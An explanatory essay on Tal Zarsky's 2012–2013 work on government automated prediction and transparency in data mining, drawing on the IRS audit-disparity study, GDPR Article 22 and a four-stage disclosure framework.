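# Tal Zarsky on automated prediction by governments and transparency in data mining (2012–2013)

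## Zarsky's short works of 2012–2013 and the government systems they discuss

Tal Zarsky is a professor of law at the University of Haifa in Israel who writes about privacy, internet policy and the use of algorithms in decisions about people. In 2012 and 2013, Zarsky published a magazine column and several book chapters about governments that use computers to help decide, for instance, which tax returns to audit or which travellers to question at a border. These governments use automated prediction, in which a computer model built on past data estimates which people or events carry a higher risk. The models Zarsky discusses come from data mining, in which software searches large datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance. Zarsky asks whether governments should work this way at all and, if so, what they should disclose.

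Zarsky had worked on the subject for a decade by then. The University of Haifa's *Prof. Tal Zarsky* page lists a first degree in law and psychology, a 2004 Columbia Law School doctorate on data mining in the internet society, and an early article, "Mine Your Own Business!", in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* (2002–2003).

### The texts and their readers

The column, "Automated Prediction: Perception, Law, and Policy", appeared in 2012 in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists. Zarsky argues that automated prediction can be fairer than the discretion of officials.

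The chapters belong to *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (2013), which Zarsky edited with two lawyers, Bart Custers and Bart Schermer, and a computer scientist, Toon Calders. Springer released the book in August 2012 with a copyright date of 2013. Chapter 17, Zarsky's *Transparency in Data Mining* (2013), covers what a government should disclose at each stage of data mining. Chapter 18, "Data Mining as Search", is about when data mining resembles an illegal search. This matters because many searches need a judge's approval beforehand, and data mining at the time did not. The four editors wrote chapter 19, "The Way Forward", together.

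The book grew out of a Dutch research project on building legal and ethical rules into data-mining software. Custers and colleagues recount that the team meant to finish within a year of October 2009, but continued after finding that the software could produce discriminatory patterns even when they deleted gender, ethnic background and nationality from the data. A panel of government and industry representatives then asked for a book that readers without technical training could follow. The chapters are therefore written for lawyers as well as computer scientists, while the column is written for computer scientists.

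Zarsky treated the same questions at greater length for lawyers. "Governmental Data Mining and its Alternatives" (2012), a 46-page article in the *Penn State Law Review*, compares data mining with four other strategies for security and law enforcement, and with a fifth that uses some data mining but tries to limit the harm. One conclusion is that the public may dislike data mining more than the alternatives even though it calls for the least scrutiny by courts, and that the majority may dislike it because it does not push risks and burdens onto weaker groups. The column gives a short version of this argument. "Transparent Predictions", published in the *University of Illinois Law Review* in 2013, returns to disclosure.

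Writing for a mixed readership affected the content of the chapters as well as their length, which is 24 pages on transparency and 14 on searches. In the search chapter, Zarsky argues from the interests that search law protects and leaves out most of the case law. The transparency chapter does little more than list the main objections to disclosure (it costs money, undermines the government's aims, helps criminals and creates stigma) and leaves fuller treatment for later work. The benefit of this approach is that Zarsky links policy choices to the technical steps at which someone has to make them. For example, he treats the tolerated error rate as a decision, rarely made public by agencies, about how many innocent people the state will bother, though a programmer may regard it as a software setting.

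### How data mining picks out a person

The US Government Accountability Office's *Data Mining* (2011) distinguishes two main kinds of government data mining. A subject-based query starts from a known person or object, such as a name or a licence plate, and gathers what the databases hold on it. A pattern-based query looks for records that fit or depart from a pattern, such as unusual travel. Zarsky writes about pattern-based queries, in which nobody is under suspicion until the computer has analysed the data.

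Zarsky takes his definition of data mining from the computer scientist Usama Fayyad and colleagues, who in 1996 described it as "identifying valid, novel, potentially useful and ultimately understandable patterns in data". The word "novel" distinguishes it from an ordinary statistical test. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* (2008) illustrates the difference with the example of a hardware shop. An analyst with a hypothesis checks whether customers who buy a hammer also buy nails, while a data-mining program compares tool purchases with home ownership, type of car, age, income and distance from the shop all at once, and reports whichever combinations stand out.

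A government agency begins by assembling data, often from several databases that other bodies built for other purposes. Analysts match records belonging to the same person and choose a kind of past event to look for in new data, such as a smuggled shipment. Software then searches the old data for combinations of factors that accompanied such events. These combinations become a predictive model, a rule or algorithm that scores new people or events. The agency runs the model on new, usually incomplete data as they arrive, and an official stops or questions the people it flags. The method relies on the assumption that past patterns still hold.

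Zarsky argues that the process is less automatic than it looks. People decide which databases to join and how to match entries between them, a step that the legal scholar Fred Cate has identified as a major source of error. For example, Custers mentions in the book's introduction that databases hold suspiciously many people born on 1 January, because "1-1" is the quickest date to type when a form requires one. A program that matches people by birthday will reproduce the resulting errors. Analysts also define what counts as an event and how strong a correlation must be before the software reports it, and afterwards they remove results they consider random, wrong or insignificant. Zarsky warns that an analyst's own outlook can enter the model unnoticed at each of these points.

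Any model of this kind produces false positives, which are people wrongly flagged as risks, and false negatives, which are real cases it fails to flag. Loosening the threshold for a flag generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. When the thing sought is rare, even an accurate model can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose that 100 of a million travellers are smugglers, and that a model catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 smugglers and 9,999 innocent people. Terrorism is far rarer than smuggling, and the Congressional Research Service also cites a Cato Institute report's argument that the few attacks each year differ too much from one another to train a valid model. In both the column and the search chapter, Zarsky assumes for the sake of argument that prediction works in at least some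 settings. This fairly isolates the legal question, but an agency still has to establish for itself that prediction works.

Models also differ in whether they are interpretable, meaning that the reasons for their results can be stated in human language. When a model weighs many variables at once, officials may only be able to tell a person who asks why they were stopped that the algorithm picked them. If the agency insists on interpretable results, an analyst has to work through the statistics, put the pattern into words and perhaps reject it as absurd. Zarsky accepts that this may reduce accuracy, since it calls for simpler models. He adopts Fayyad's definition, which requires patterns to be "ultimately understandable", but notes that this requirement is open to debate.

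### Tax audits, border screening and Total Information Awareness

Zarsky's main examples are three American systems. The first is the selection of tax returns for audit. The US government receives more than 100 million returns a year, and computers use past behaviour to select a very small share of them. The tax authority keeps the details of the selection formula secret.

The chapter on transparency gives more space to traveller screening. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Automated Targeting System. Its cargo modules began operating in 1997 and its passenger module in 1999. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, the public learned only in November 2006 that the department had for years been making "risk assessments" of millions of people who crossed the border. The EFF sued for more information the next month. The system drew on seven large government databases and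 on airline reservations.

Zarsky writes that DHS "is currently using (and further developing) data mining technology" to control entry and exit at airports. But in a footnote to the same passage, he cites the department's December 2010 report to Congress as stating that data mining was not yet used for this purpose but might be later. The two statements contradict each other unless "data mining" means something different in each.

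The passenger module probably does not count as data mining under Fayyad's definition, which requires the process to produce something novel, because it largely searched for patterns that officers already knew. The DHS Privacy Office told Congress that the module's rules for travellers were based on past investigations and intelligence "rather than derived through data mining", though analysts might later use data mining to refine them. In a later description of the system, DHS still traced the patterns to officers' experience, analysis of suspicious trends, and intelligence. The module gave travellers no risk score, unlike its cargo counterpart, and officers made the final decision. Searches for known patterns do count as data mining under the definition that Congress wrote into law, which covers pattern-based searches that "discover or locate" a sign of terrorist or criminal activity. The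 Privacy Office's *Data Mining* (2008), an earlier report in the same series, reproduces that definition. The opening of the 2010 report, which beSpacific's *DHS Privacy Office 2010 Data Mining Report to Congress* reproduces, again counts the department's programmes as data mining in the statutory sense.

Zarsky's leading example is therefore weaker than the surrounding text suggests. It shows a computer applying rules that people wrote, but does little to show a computer finding patterns that no person had thought of. This difference matters a great deal for disclosure because an agency could publish or withhold a written list of rules like any other document, whereas a model that keeps changing as it learns has no such list.

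There was also little public evidence that the screening worked. The DHS Privacy Office reported that physical searches regularly confirmed the system's warnings about cargo. For travellers, it described faster checks across many databases but did not say how many flagged people turned out to pose a risk. Three years later, GAO examined six of the department's systems, including the passenger module, and found that all six programme offices had taken some steps to evaluate effectiveness and privacy but none had taken every key step. Meanwhile, the tool's use spread from cargo to international travellers, and by 2017, according to EPIC, the department had extended its risk assessments to the Transportation Security Administration's airline passenger records. Zarsky and others call this spread of a tool beyond its approved purpose "function creep".

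The remaining example, Total Information Awareness, never became a working system. In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office to develop prototypes that would help detect terrorist groups. These included software to search vast quantities of data, such as visa applications, car rentals and ticket purchases, for patterns that suggested an attack was being prepared. Other parts of the project dealt with translation and with sharing information between agencies. Congress barred funding for the project as a whole in September 2003. Zarsky mentions a wide suspicion that similar work continued. The Congressional Research Service supports this, reporting that the Act that ended the project also let unspecified parts of it continue in the Defense Department's classified budget, subject to restrictions on analysing information about US citizens.

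Zarsky thinks it fair to assume that a lack of transparency contributed to the hostile reaction. It may have, but the sequence of events only partly supports this. Loud opposition began soon after the office's director, John Poindexter, presented the project at a DARPA conference in August 2002. Critics objected to its plan to track individuals' data trails, to Poindexter's alleged role in the Iran-contra scandal, and to a logo in which an eye on top of a pyramid looked down over the globe. DARPA had disclosed these things, which suggests that openness may not win the public over.

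### From more automation to planned disclosure

In the column, Zarsky wants a larger role for automated prediction, but he concedes near the end that the models are opaque, partly by design and partly because they are complex. He proposes "proper planning of disclosure processes", which the short column had no room to describe. The chapter on transparency provides that plan by dividing the process into four stages and testing four reasons for disclosure against each.

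"The Way Forward" discusses why privacy protection should rely so heavily on disclosure. Privacy law has traditionally acted before any analysis, by limiting what an organisation may collect, requiring names to be removed, and restricting the data's use to a stated purpose. Custers and colleagues argue that data mining defeats all three measures.

They argue that limits on collection fail because organisations now get most of their data from one another rather than from the data subject, the person whose information is analysed. People cannot control a record if they don't know who holds it, and copies are nearly impossible to recall. Even refusing to answer achieves little, because software can estimate the missing entry from other people's data. Anonymity fails because patterns found in a nameless database can be applied to identifiable people. If the database shows that drivers of white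 cars have fewer accidents, and an insurer applies this to John, who drives one, the insurer has created a new fact about John that he never disclosed and may never hear of. Deleting a forbidden factor such as ethnicity does not help much either, because a permitted one, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for it. Requiring organisations to state their purposes also does little, because they word them so broadly that they exclude almost nothing, and change them while keeping the old data. An analyst looking for unknown patterns also cannot say beforehand what the results will be used for.

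The four editors would shift effort to what happens afterwards: detecting discrimination and breaches of privacy, holding someone liable, giving redress, and telling people how their data are used. They also want software designed to avoid discriminatory models, but admit that none of the techniques in the book can guarantee a model that would survive a court challenge. Checking for proxies is also awkward, because an auditor may need to know each person's ethnicity to find out whether postcode is a proxy for it.

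Parts of this case are overstated. Claude Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty about a message. It does not imply that information must spread, as the editors suggest when they cite his information theory to support the claim about copies. The practical observation doesn't depend on that theory. The point about missing entries is weaker for individuals than for groups because a group average often misdescribes an individual, so a person who withholds information may still keep something private. Zarsky also retains some limits set in advance. The column proposes that the law confine prediction tools to the contexts for which they were approved, and one of the remedies in the search chapter is to reserve data mining for the tasks that need it most. Unlike the discredited limits on data collection, these restrict how the tool is used, and a legislature can write them without knowing what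 patterns the software will find.

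## Deciding whether a computer should choose whom to check

An agency that cannot check everybody has to choose whom to check, and Zarsky's column in *Communications of the ACM* considers whether officials or a predictive model should make that choice. The column assumes that prediction works in some settings. A common complaint is that a computer error will sometimes send officials after innocent people, and that people tend to accept a computer's decision without question. Zarsky accepts that this is a real problem but replies that without the model, officials would decide, and they make mistakes too.

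Many people would prefer officials' mistakes to a computer's, because someone can question an official, find the faulty reasoning and put things right for the person affected. Zarsky answers that minorities bear more of the officials' wrongful checks, because officials are prone to hidden bias, a systematic and often unconscious tendency to treat members of a group worse. Automation reduces discretion, which leaves less room for this bias.

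The majority therefore stands to lose from automated prediction. Officials seldom single out its members wrongly, and those they do stop can appeal to another human being, who will probably be sympathetic. Zarsky calls the majority's discontent "rational, yet socially unacceptable" and concludes that governments should ignore it. The column also raises a more radical view, that the media's hostility to automated prediction is a ploy to protect the "haves", but its argument does not depend on this.

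Zarsky is right to insist on comparing automated selection with selection by officials, since an error rate means little until someone has measured the alternative. But in the column he assumes that the model works well while counting all the officials' faults. He also treats the choice as one between a fully automated system and a fully human one, when most real systems combine the two. If a model picks which travellers to check at a border, officers lose discretion over that choice but still decide how long to question the travellers and whether to open their bags.

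### How hidden bias gets into the records

Zarsky concedes that hidden bias may "migrate" into the model, because governments have collected data on minorities in an unbalanced way for years. In an invented example, two groups of 100,000 people break a rule at the same rate, 1 per cent. Officials have checked 2,000 people in the first group (2 per cent) and 6,000 in the second (6 per cent), so their records contain 20 breaches for the first group and 60 for the second. A model that learns from breaches per head will rate the second group three times as risky (0.06 per cent against 0.02 per cent). Dividing breaches by the number of checks instead gives 1 per cent for both groups.

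If the agency doesn't make that correction and divides next year's 8,000 checks by the model's three-to-one ratio, the second group again gets 6,000 checks and the first 2,000. Officials again find 60 breaches in the second group and 20 in the first, and the new records seem to confirm the model.

Dividing the breaches found by the number of checks works here only because officials were no better than chance at picking offenders in either group. If they had been better at it in the first group, and found 60 breaches in their 2,000 checks, the corrected figures would make that group look three times as risky, although both groups still break the rule at the same rate. Checking some people at random, whatever the model predicts, is more reliable, but most of these checks will fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

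The column also proposes restricting the use of problematic factors and their proxies, and correcting the model's outputs. Neither remedy addresses the choice of what the model should predict, which turned out to matter a great deal in the column's opening example.

### Racial disparities in American tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record race, so the researchers used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways, one expected to understate it and the other to overstate it. This expectation held when they tested it on about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race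 they could look up in North Carolina's voter records.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. In the researchers' main calculation, about 70 per cent of the gap arose because the IRS audited Black people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, more often than other claimants. Only about a fifth arose because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more often than most people. An automated program selected about three-quarters of the audited claims without an examiner's review.

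To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know about errors on returns that the IRS had not chosen to audit. The agency also audits a random sample of returns each year for research, and they used nearly 72,000 of these audits to simulate other ways of choosing among claimants, keeping the total number of audits the same. Some simulations targeted wrongly claimed credits, and others targeted underreported tax from any source. For each target, the researchers simulated selection by a predictive model and by an imaginary selector that already knew the true amounts.

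| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Model predicting wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Model predicting all underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect knowledge of all underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. Large errors in credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and these errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The researchers suggest that the rules are partly responsible, because people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support that child. Business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit underreport the largest sums of tax, and they are disproportionately not Black.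 But auditing them costs about $370 a return, compared with $23 for other claimants.

The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Choosing audits with perfect knowledge of wrongly claimed credits would still have produced a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap was nearly 2. The researchers also found signs that prediction errors differed by race. For instance, the IRS uses birth records to check claims, and these records omit the father's identity more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

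The study undermines the simplest version of Zarsky's argument. For most of these audits, no official exercised discretion over individual returns and the software was not given anyone's race, yet a large disparity appeared. Limiting discretion is therefore not enough to protect a minority. The study did not compare the software with officials, so it does not show that officials would have chosen more fairly. It also illustrates an advantage of automation, because researchers could rerun the selection with a different target and measure the result, which nobody can do with the past hunches of thousands of officers.

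It also counts against Zarsky's suggestion in the Penn State article that data mining spares weaker groups, because here an automated system burdened one. The high audit rate for this credit goes back to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved its funding in return for stricter enforcement. A political majority that can influence what a model looks for has less reason to fear the model than Zarsky supposes.

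In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that the agency did not and would not consider race in choosing cases, and explained how it would address the racial disparity in audits. That September the IRS (2023) told the same senator that internal work had validated the study's general findings. It had made a first round of changes to how it selected credit claims for audit, and tests suggested these would find more money per case and narrow the gap. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Black taxpayers had made 21 per cent of the claims and received 43 per cent of the audits, and Werfel said the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number of these audits. Treasury's Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) added that the IRS had stopped taking a fixed number of cases from the stream of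 credit claims and now picked the most productive cases as returns came in. Establishing how far the gap has closed would require repeating the study.

### Whose objections count

The column's conclusion that governments should ignore the majority's objections depends on a claim about who objects and why. Zarsky offers no data on whether minorities would prefer a model to an official. In *Data Mining as Search* (2013), Zarsky writes that surveys on how intrusive people find data mining would be "near-impossible" to conduct, because the answers depend on how well people understand the technology and its alternatives. Yet the same chapter cites empirical work on public attitudes as evidence that data mining makes people anxious, and *Government Data Mining and the Fourth Amendment* describes a study of lay people's views on the subject.

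The column's claim that objections to automated prediction come from a privileged majority looks testable. A survey could describe a border check, give some respondents the error rates of an officer and a model, and ask people from different groups which should choose whom to search. If Zarsky is right, minorities should favour the model more than the majority does, at least when they know that the officers are biased. Until someone shows this, his claim is a hypothesis about motives.

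Even if the hypothesis were confirmed, we should not ignore the objections, because people who benefit from the present system can still be right about the faults of its replacement. Rona-Tas (2020) compares human and algorithmic prediction in consumer credit, college admissions and criminal justice, and argues that people have good reasons to rely on human judgement. One is that successful predictions can become self-fulfilling. This is a danger for minorities in particular, as the invented example of the two groups suggests.

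### What Zarsky argued in 2025

Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, and Zarsky again compare algorithms with human decision-makers in *Fair-Enough AI* (2025). They still think that critics who reject an algorithm too often forget to examine what would replace it. They now cite studies in which algorithms would have helped applicants from racial minorities in hiring, picked more women as company directors, and removed bias from consumer lending.

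Most of this evidence comes from business, where the people using the model soon find out whether an employee performed well or a borrower repaid. The evidence on courts is closer to Zarsky's subject and less encouraging. One cited study examined a law that required judges to consider risk scores before deciding whom to detain. Detention fell at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits, and the study found no promising reduction in the racial gap.

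Their position has changed since 2012. They no longer say that governments should ignore the majority, and they write that nobody should presume an algorithm to be ethical. They regard the choice of what to predict as the most consequential point where bias can enter, which fits the tax findings well. They have also moved away from the column's advice to restrict sensitive factors, because a model with access to race or sex can sometimes make fewer biased errors, although using such data carries a serious legal risk in the United States. They now also ask whether to distinguish between people at all, which the column did not address. If the available measures are too noisy, a lottery or a queue may be fairer than any prediction, which for a government deciding whom to check means random selection.

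Where the law sets no priorities, their standard is modest. An algorithm is "fair enough" if its developers have removed every needless flaw and made the unavoidable trade-offs deliberately. This leaves a lot open in the tax case. Predicting all underreported tax would have found more money and removed the disadvantage to Black claimants, so the IRS's choice not to do so looks like a needless flaw. But it would also have made each audit cost many times more, so the agency could have called the same choice a trade-off. A private developer may need that latitude, but a tax authority's decision about which group to burden is political, and it seems wrong to leave it to whoever builds the model.

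Other scholars doubt that the comparison is the right place to start. Xiang, in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, calls the question of whether humans or machines are more biased a red herring, because AI reflects the patterns of the society that made it. This is a useful warning about data, but an agency choosing how to select travellers still needs to know which method will wrong fewer of them. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects that an algorithm's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people, which depends on the organisation that uses it. A test of Zarsky's claim would therefore have to compare whole systems, including what officers do after the computer flags someone.

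### Reusing data and requiring human review

The column describes two legal principles that hinder automated prediction. Under the first, an organisation should not use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. The second forbids automated processes that substantially affect a person unless a human reviews them. Both appeared in the European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995. Zarsky pointed out that both had exceptions and wanted lawmakers to consider using those exceptions where prediction was effective.

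Both principles remain in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018. The GDPR allows an organisation to reuse data for a compatible purpose, and lets legislatures authorise other uses for aims such as public security and taxation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by listing purposes that count as compatible, including detecting crime and assessing tax.

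Article 22 of the GDPR contains the rule on human review. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The exception for laws matters most for governments. Police work falls under a separate directive with a similar rule.

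For years an organisation could argue that Article 22 did not apply because an employee made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may cover a government model even if an official approves every case, provided that officials nearly always follow the model. It is less clear whether being selected for a check affects a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. An audit that freezes a poor family's tax refund probably does, though a brief extra look at a suitcase probably doesn't.

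Legislators have since moved in the direction Zarsky wanted. The British Act of 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if people can learn of them, contest them and obtain human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The main change would make it easier for companies to automate decisions about contracts, so it would matter less to governments, which already rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

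Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes, but they can also put back the hidden bias that automation was supposed to remove. That risk supports the column's original argument. Bambauer and Zarsky cite a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of judges who received risk scores before sentencing. The judges were substantially harsher on Black defendants than on other defendants with the same score. In another study, staff at child-protection centres who departed from a model's recommendation tended to move more Black families into the high-risk category. An agency that requires human review should therefore record when reviewers overrule the model and compare the results by group. Bambauer and Zarsky leave aside whether people have a right to a human decision regardless of accuracy.

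### Data mining as a search

In the United States, an agency must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Zarsky accepts in the search chapter that courts would probably not consider data mining a search, because American law gives people little further protection once the government has lawfully obtained their data. He instead asks which interests search law protects and whether data mining harms them.

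One such interest is freedom from psychological intrusion. People may feel invaded when software analyses their records, especially if it predicts behaviour from traits that they kept secret or had not noticed in themselves. The obstacle is that some people would find it worse to have an officer read their file, and may not mind a program at all. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to extend protection to computer searches on this ground, although a dissenting judge took the idea seriously. Zarsky suggests greater transparency as a remedy, on the theory that people who understand the process will fear it less, although the public reaction to Total Information Awareness suggests that they may fear it more.

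Search law also limits the power of the state, but a court or a statute has already applied that limit when the government collected the data. Justifying a second limit requires accepting that pieces of data reveal more together than they do separately, an idea that American lawyers call the mosaic theory. A federal appeals court adopted it in 2010 in a case about tracking a car by GPS. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in the same case in 2012, but on other grounds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court went some way towards the theory by requiring a warrant for a week of a person's phone-location records. But that ruling concerned how the government obtains records, and data mining often begins with records that it already holds.

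Because of this concern, Zarsky proposes reserving data mining for the most pressing tasks, which would require technical safeguards and close supervision. He notices an odd consequence of this reasoning, which is that the case for restricting data mining gets stronger as data mining works better. The column also assumes that prediction works, but uses this to argue for more of it. An agency that accepts both texts therefore has to show that its model is effective and then accept tighter supervision because it works.

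The remaining interest is protection from "fishing expeditions", in which officials search the affairs of people who are not under suspicion in the hope of finding something. If the government may analyse lawfully obtained data however it likes, pattern-based data mining is not legally a fishing expedition, even though it looks like a perfect example of one. Zarsky thinks the problem is treating a search as all or nothing, and draws on the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin's proposal for a sliding scale. Scanning one person's records might count as a tiny intrusion, but across a whole population these intrusions add up to a large one, which could be disproportionate if the benefit is small or uncertain.

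A sliding scale need not lead to strict limits, though. The version in *Government Data Mining and the Fourth Amendment* requires the strongest justification when officials seek private data about a particular target, and less when they use anonymised records or are trying to identify an unknown perpetrator. Officials could therefore need less justification for a mass scan than for a search for one named suspect.

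To address the breadth of data mining, Zarsky suggests doing less of it or using anonymised data. Anonymity protects the data subjects but does little for the affected persons, whom officials later stop because of a prediction. Zarsky also warns that remedies for different harms may conflict, as in the tax study. Treasury economists needed taxpayers' names and addresses to estimate race, so permanently removing those details from the agency's records would have protected privacy but made the racial disparity much harder to find.

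## Deciding what to disclose about the data and the analysis

An agency that uses a model to choose whom to check also has to decide how much to tell the public about it. Many people were calling for transparency in data mining by 2013, but Zarsky points out in *Transparency in data mining* that scholars had not properly distinguished the parts of the process that an agency might disclose. Zarsky's four stages separate those parts.

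Stage A is collecting the data and joining the databases, stage B is analysing them, stage C is using the resulting model, and stage D is studying the results. Disclosure takes a different kind of work at each stage. An agency already knows which databases it uses, so it only has to publish the list. Its analysts may be matching records without any rules, so it may have to write some before it can explain how they do it. At stage D it may have to do new research, because nobody knows how many real cases a model has missed until someone looks for them.

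Zarsky accepts that a democratic government should be open, and makes openness the default. But the objections to disclosure are strong, and an agency cannot weigh them properly without knowing what a particular disclosure would achieve. A general right to openness also applies equally to the list of databases and to the model itself, so it does not help an agency that is willing to publish one but not the other. Zarsky therefore uses four narrower reasons for disclosure to decide how much to disclose at each stage.

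### Four reasons and what each one needs

Fear of public shame may keep officials honest. Zarsky takes this idea from Louis Brandeis, an American judge who championed publicity to promote fairness, and argues that it works only under certain conditions. The public has to be interested, although a few experts can be enough at first if others spread their findings. There also has to be an identifiable official who cares about being shamed. This is doubtful at stages A and B, where junior analysts and IT staff make many of the decisions and may have changed jobs by the time anyone notices a mistake. Finally, the official must have broken a norm that people already share, such as those against careless work or singling people out by religion. Shame does little where people have not settled on a norm, such as how many innocent people a model may flag.

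Disclosure can also let an agency draw on outside expertise, which Zarsky calls crowdsourcing. Outside specialists together have more knowledge and time than the agency's own staff, and Zarsky expects some of them to check its methods without pay, whether as a hobby, out of public spirit or for academic research. Because the agency does not need everyone's help, it can sometimes get this benefit by showing the material only to a selected group.

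The data subject's claim rests on the idea that people should control their personal information, or at least be told how others use it. Because government databases cover almost everyone, Zarsky thinks that notifying data subjects should in practice mean notifying the whole public. But he mostly limits this reason to the early stages, arguing that people hand their data to companies easily and lose interest in what happens to it later. He acknowledges that this differs from European data protection law. The argument is also weak when applied to governments, because people can leave a shop if they dislike how it uses their data but must still file tax returns.

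People singled out by officials have a claim to know why. An explanation treats them with respect and lets them object if the facts are wrong. Few people are singled out at any one time, but Zarsky would still publish the information to everyone. Otherwise, those who receive explanations will post them online, and the resulting partial picture could suggest discrimination where there is none.

In Zarsky's summary, the four reasons have roughly these strengths:

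| Stage | Shaming officials | Outside expertise | Data subject's control | Affected person's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: collecting data | Strong for the list of datasets, weak for record matching | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| B: analysing data | Weak for software, strong for error levels | Strong for software | Weak | Weak for software, partial for error levels |
| C: using the model | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong |
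| D: studying results | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The entry for shaming and error levels does not fit Zarsky's own conditions. He expects the public to care about the balance between accuracy and security, and concludes that publicity will be an effective check. Yet he places false positives in a "gray area" where norms have not formed, and an official cannot feel much shame at breaking a norm that does not exist. A better reason to publish error levels is that people could then argue about them and vote accordingly. Zarsky mentions public discussion and democratic pressure, but leaves the analysis of democratic pressure to future work.

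### Stage A: datasets and record matching

For stage A, Zarsky recommends publishing the list of datasets used in the analysis. The choice of data is easy to understand and likely to cause an uproar if it is objectionable. He sees little risk in revealing it, provided that the agency can leave out databases that are themselves secret. Only data subjects have a good claim to see the contents of the datasets, and only the data about themselves.

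Zarsky would keep the technical work of matching records out of public view and have the agency audit it internally with help from selected experts. Few members of the public would read a matching protocol, and shaming the analyst who wrote it would achieve little.

This leaves one of the most error-prone steps to the agency's own auditors, who may have little desire to find mistakes. The data subject's right of access could partly compensate. If a program has merged the records of two people with the same name and birthday, either of them might spot the error immediately on seeing the file, while an auditor who samples a few hundred records could easily miss it. Individual access therefore helps check matching as well as protect privacy, although Zarsky does not make this connection.

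### Stage B: software and error levels

Zarsky finds that governments tell the public almost nothing about stage B, and writes that "This must change." He treats the software and the policy choices separately. Outside experts are most likely to find faults in the code, but publishing it could reveal trade secrets and weaken the scheme. As a compromise, he proposes showing it to a selected group from across the industry, who could not share it commercially but could warn the public if they found a hidden agenda in it.

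Error levels, however, should be public. An invented example shows how much they matter. Of 1,000,000 travellers, 100 are smugglers, and the agency can run its model at either of two settings.

| | First setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers caught | 80 | 50 |
| Smugglers missed | 20 | 50 |
| Innocent travellers flagged | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Innocent travellers flagged per smuggler caught | 125 | 20 |

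Moving from the stricter setting to the first catches 30 more smugglers and flags about 9,000 more innocent people, or 300 for each extra smuggler. If a check takes ten minutes, innocent travellers lose 50 hours for each extra smuggler caught. Statistics alone aren't enough to choose between the settings. The extra checks may be worthwhile if the smugglers carry explosives and not worthwhile if they carry cigarettes. It also matters whether the 9,000 people come from every part of the population or mostly from one.

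Zarsky says the technical terms for these error levels are "support" and "confidence", which is not quite right. Both describe a rule of the form "if X, then Y". Support is the share of all records in which X and Y occur together. Confidence is the share of the records with X that also have Y. Analysts commonly set a minimum for each, so the software ignores patterns that are too rare or too unreliable.

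At the first setting, the rule "if the model flags a traveller, that traveller is a smuggler" has a support of 0.008 per cent, because the model correctly flags 80 of 1,000,000 travellers. Its confidence is about 0.8 per cent, because 80 of the 10,079 people the model flags are smugglers. The model's error rates are 1 per cent for false positives, since it wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent travellers, and 20 per cent for false negatives, since it misses 20 of the 100 smugglers.

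Confidence also depends on how common smuggling is. With 1,000 smugglers among the million travellers and the same error rates, it would rise to about 7 per cent. Support would still be 0.008 per cent if the model had caught only 80 of 10,000 smugglers, so an agency that published only confidence and support would hide its false negatives. It would do better to publish the number of people flagged, the number of flags that proved correct, and an estimate of the cases missed, which it could get by checking a random sample of unflagged travellers.

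### Danaher's criticism of the four reasons

The philosopher Danaher (2014) discusses the same four reasons in *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)*, drawing on "Transparent Predictions", Zarsky's longer article, which uses three stages instead of four. He doubts that shaming and crowdsourcing are separate reasons, since both seem to appeal to a better outcome without an account of what makes it better. He then suggests keeping the distinction by treating one as a matter of fairness and the other as a matter of general well-being.

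Shaming changes what officials want to do, so a skilled agency with a prejudiced director needs publicity. A well-meaning agency with a faulty model needs outside experts, who can change what its officials know how to do. Because shaming and outside expertise also call for different audiences, Zarsky can recommend disclosing the software to a closed group and publishing the error levels in full.

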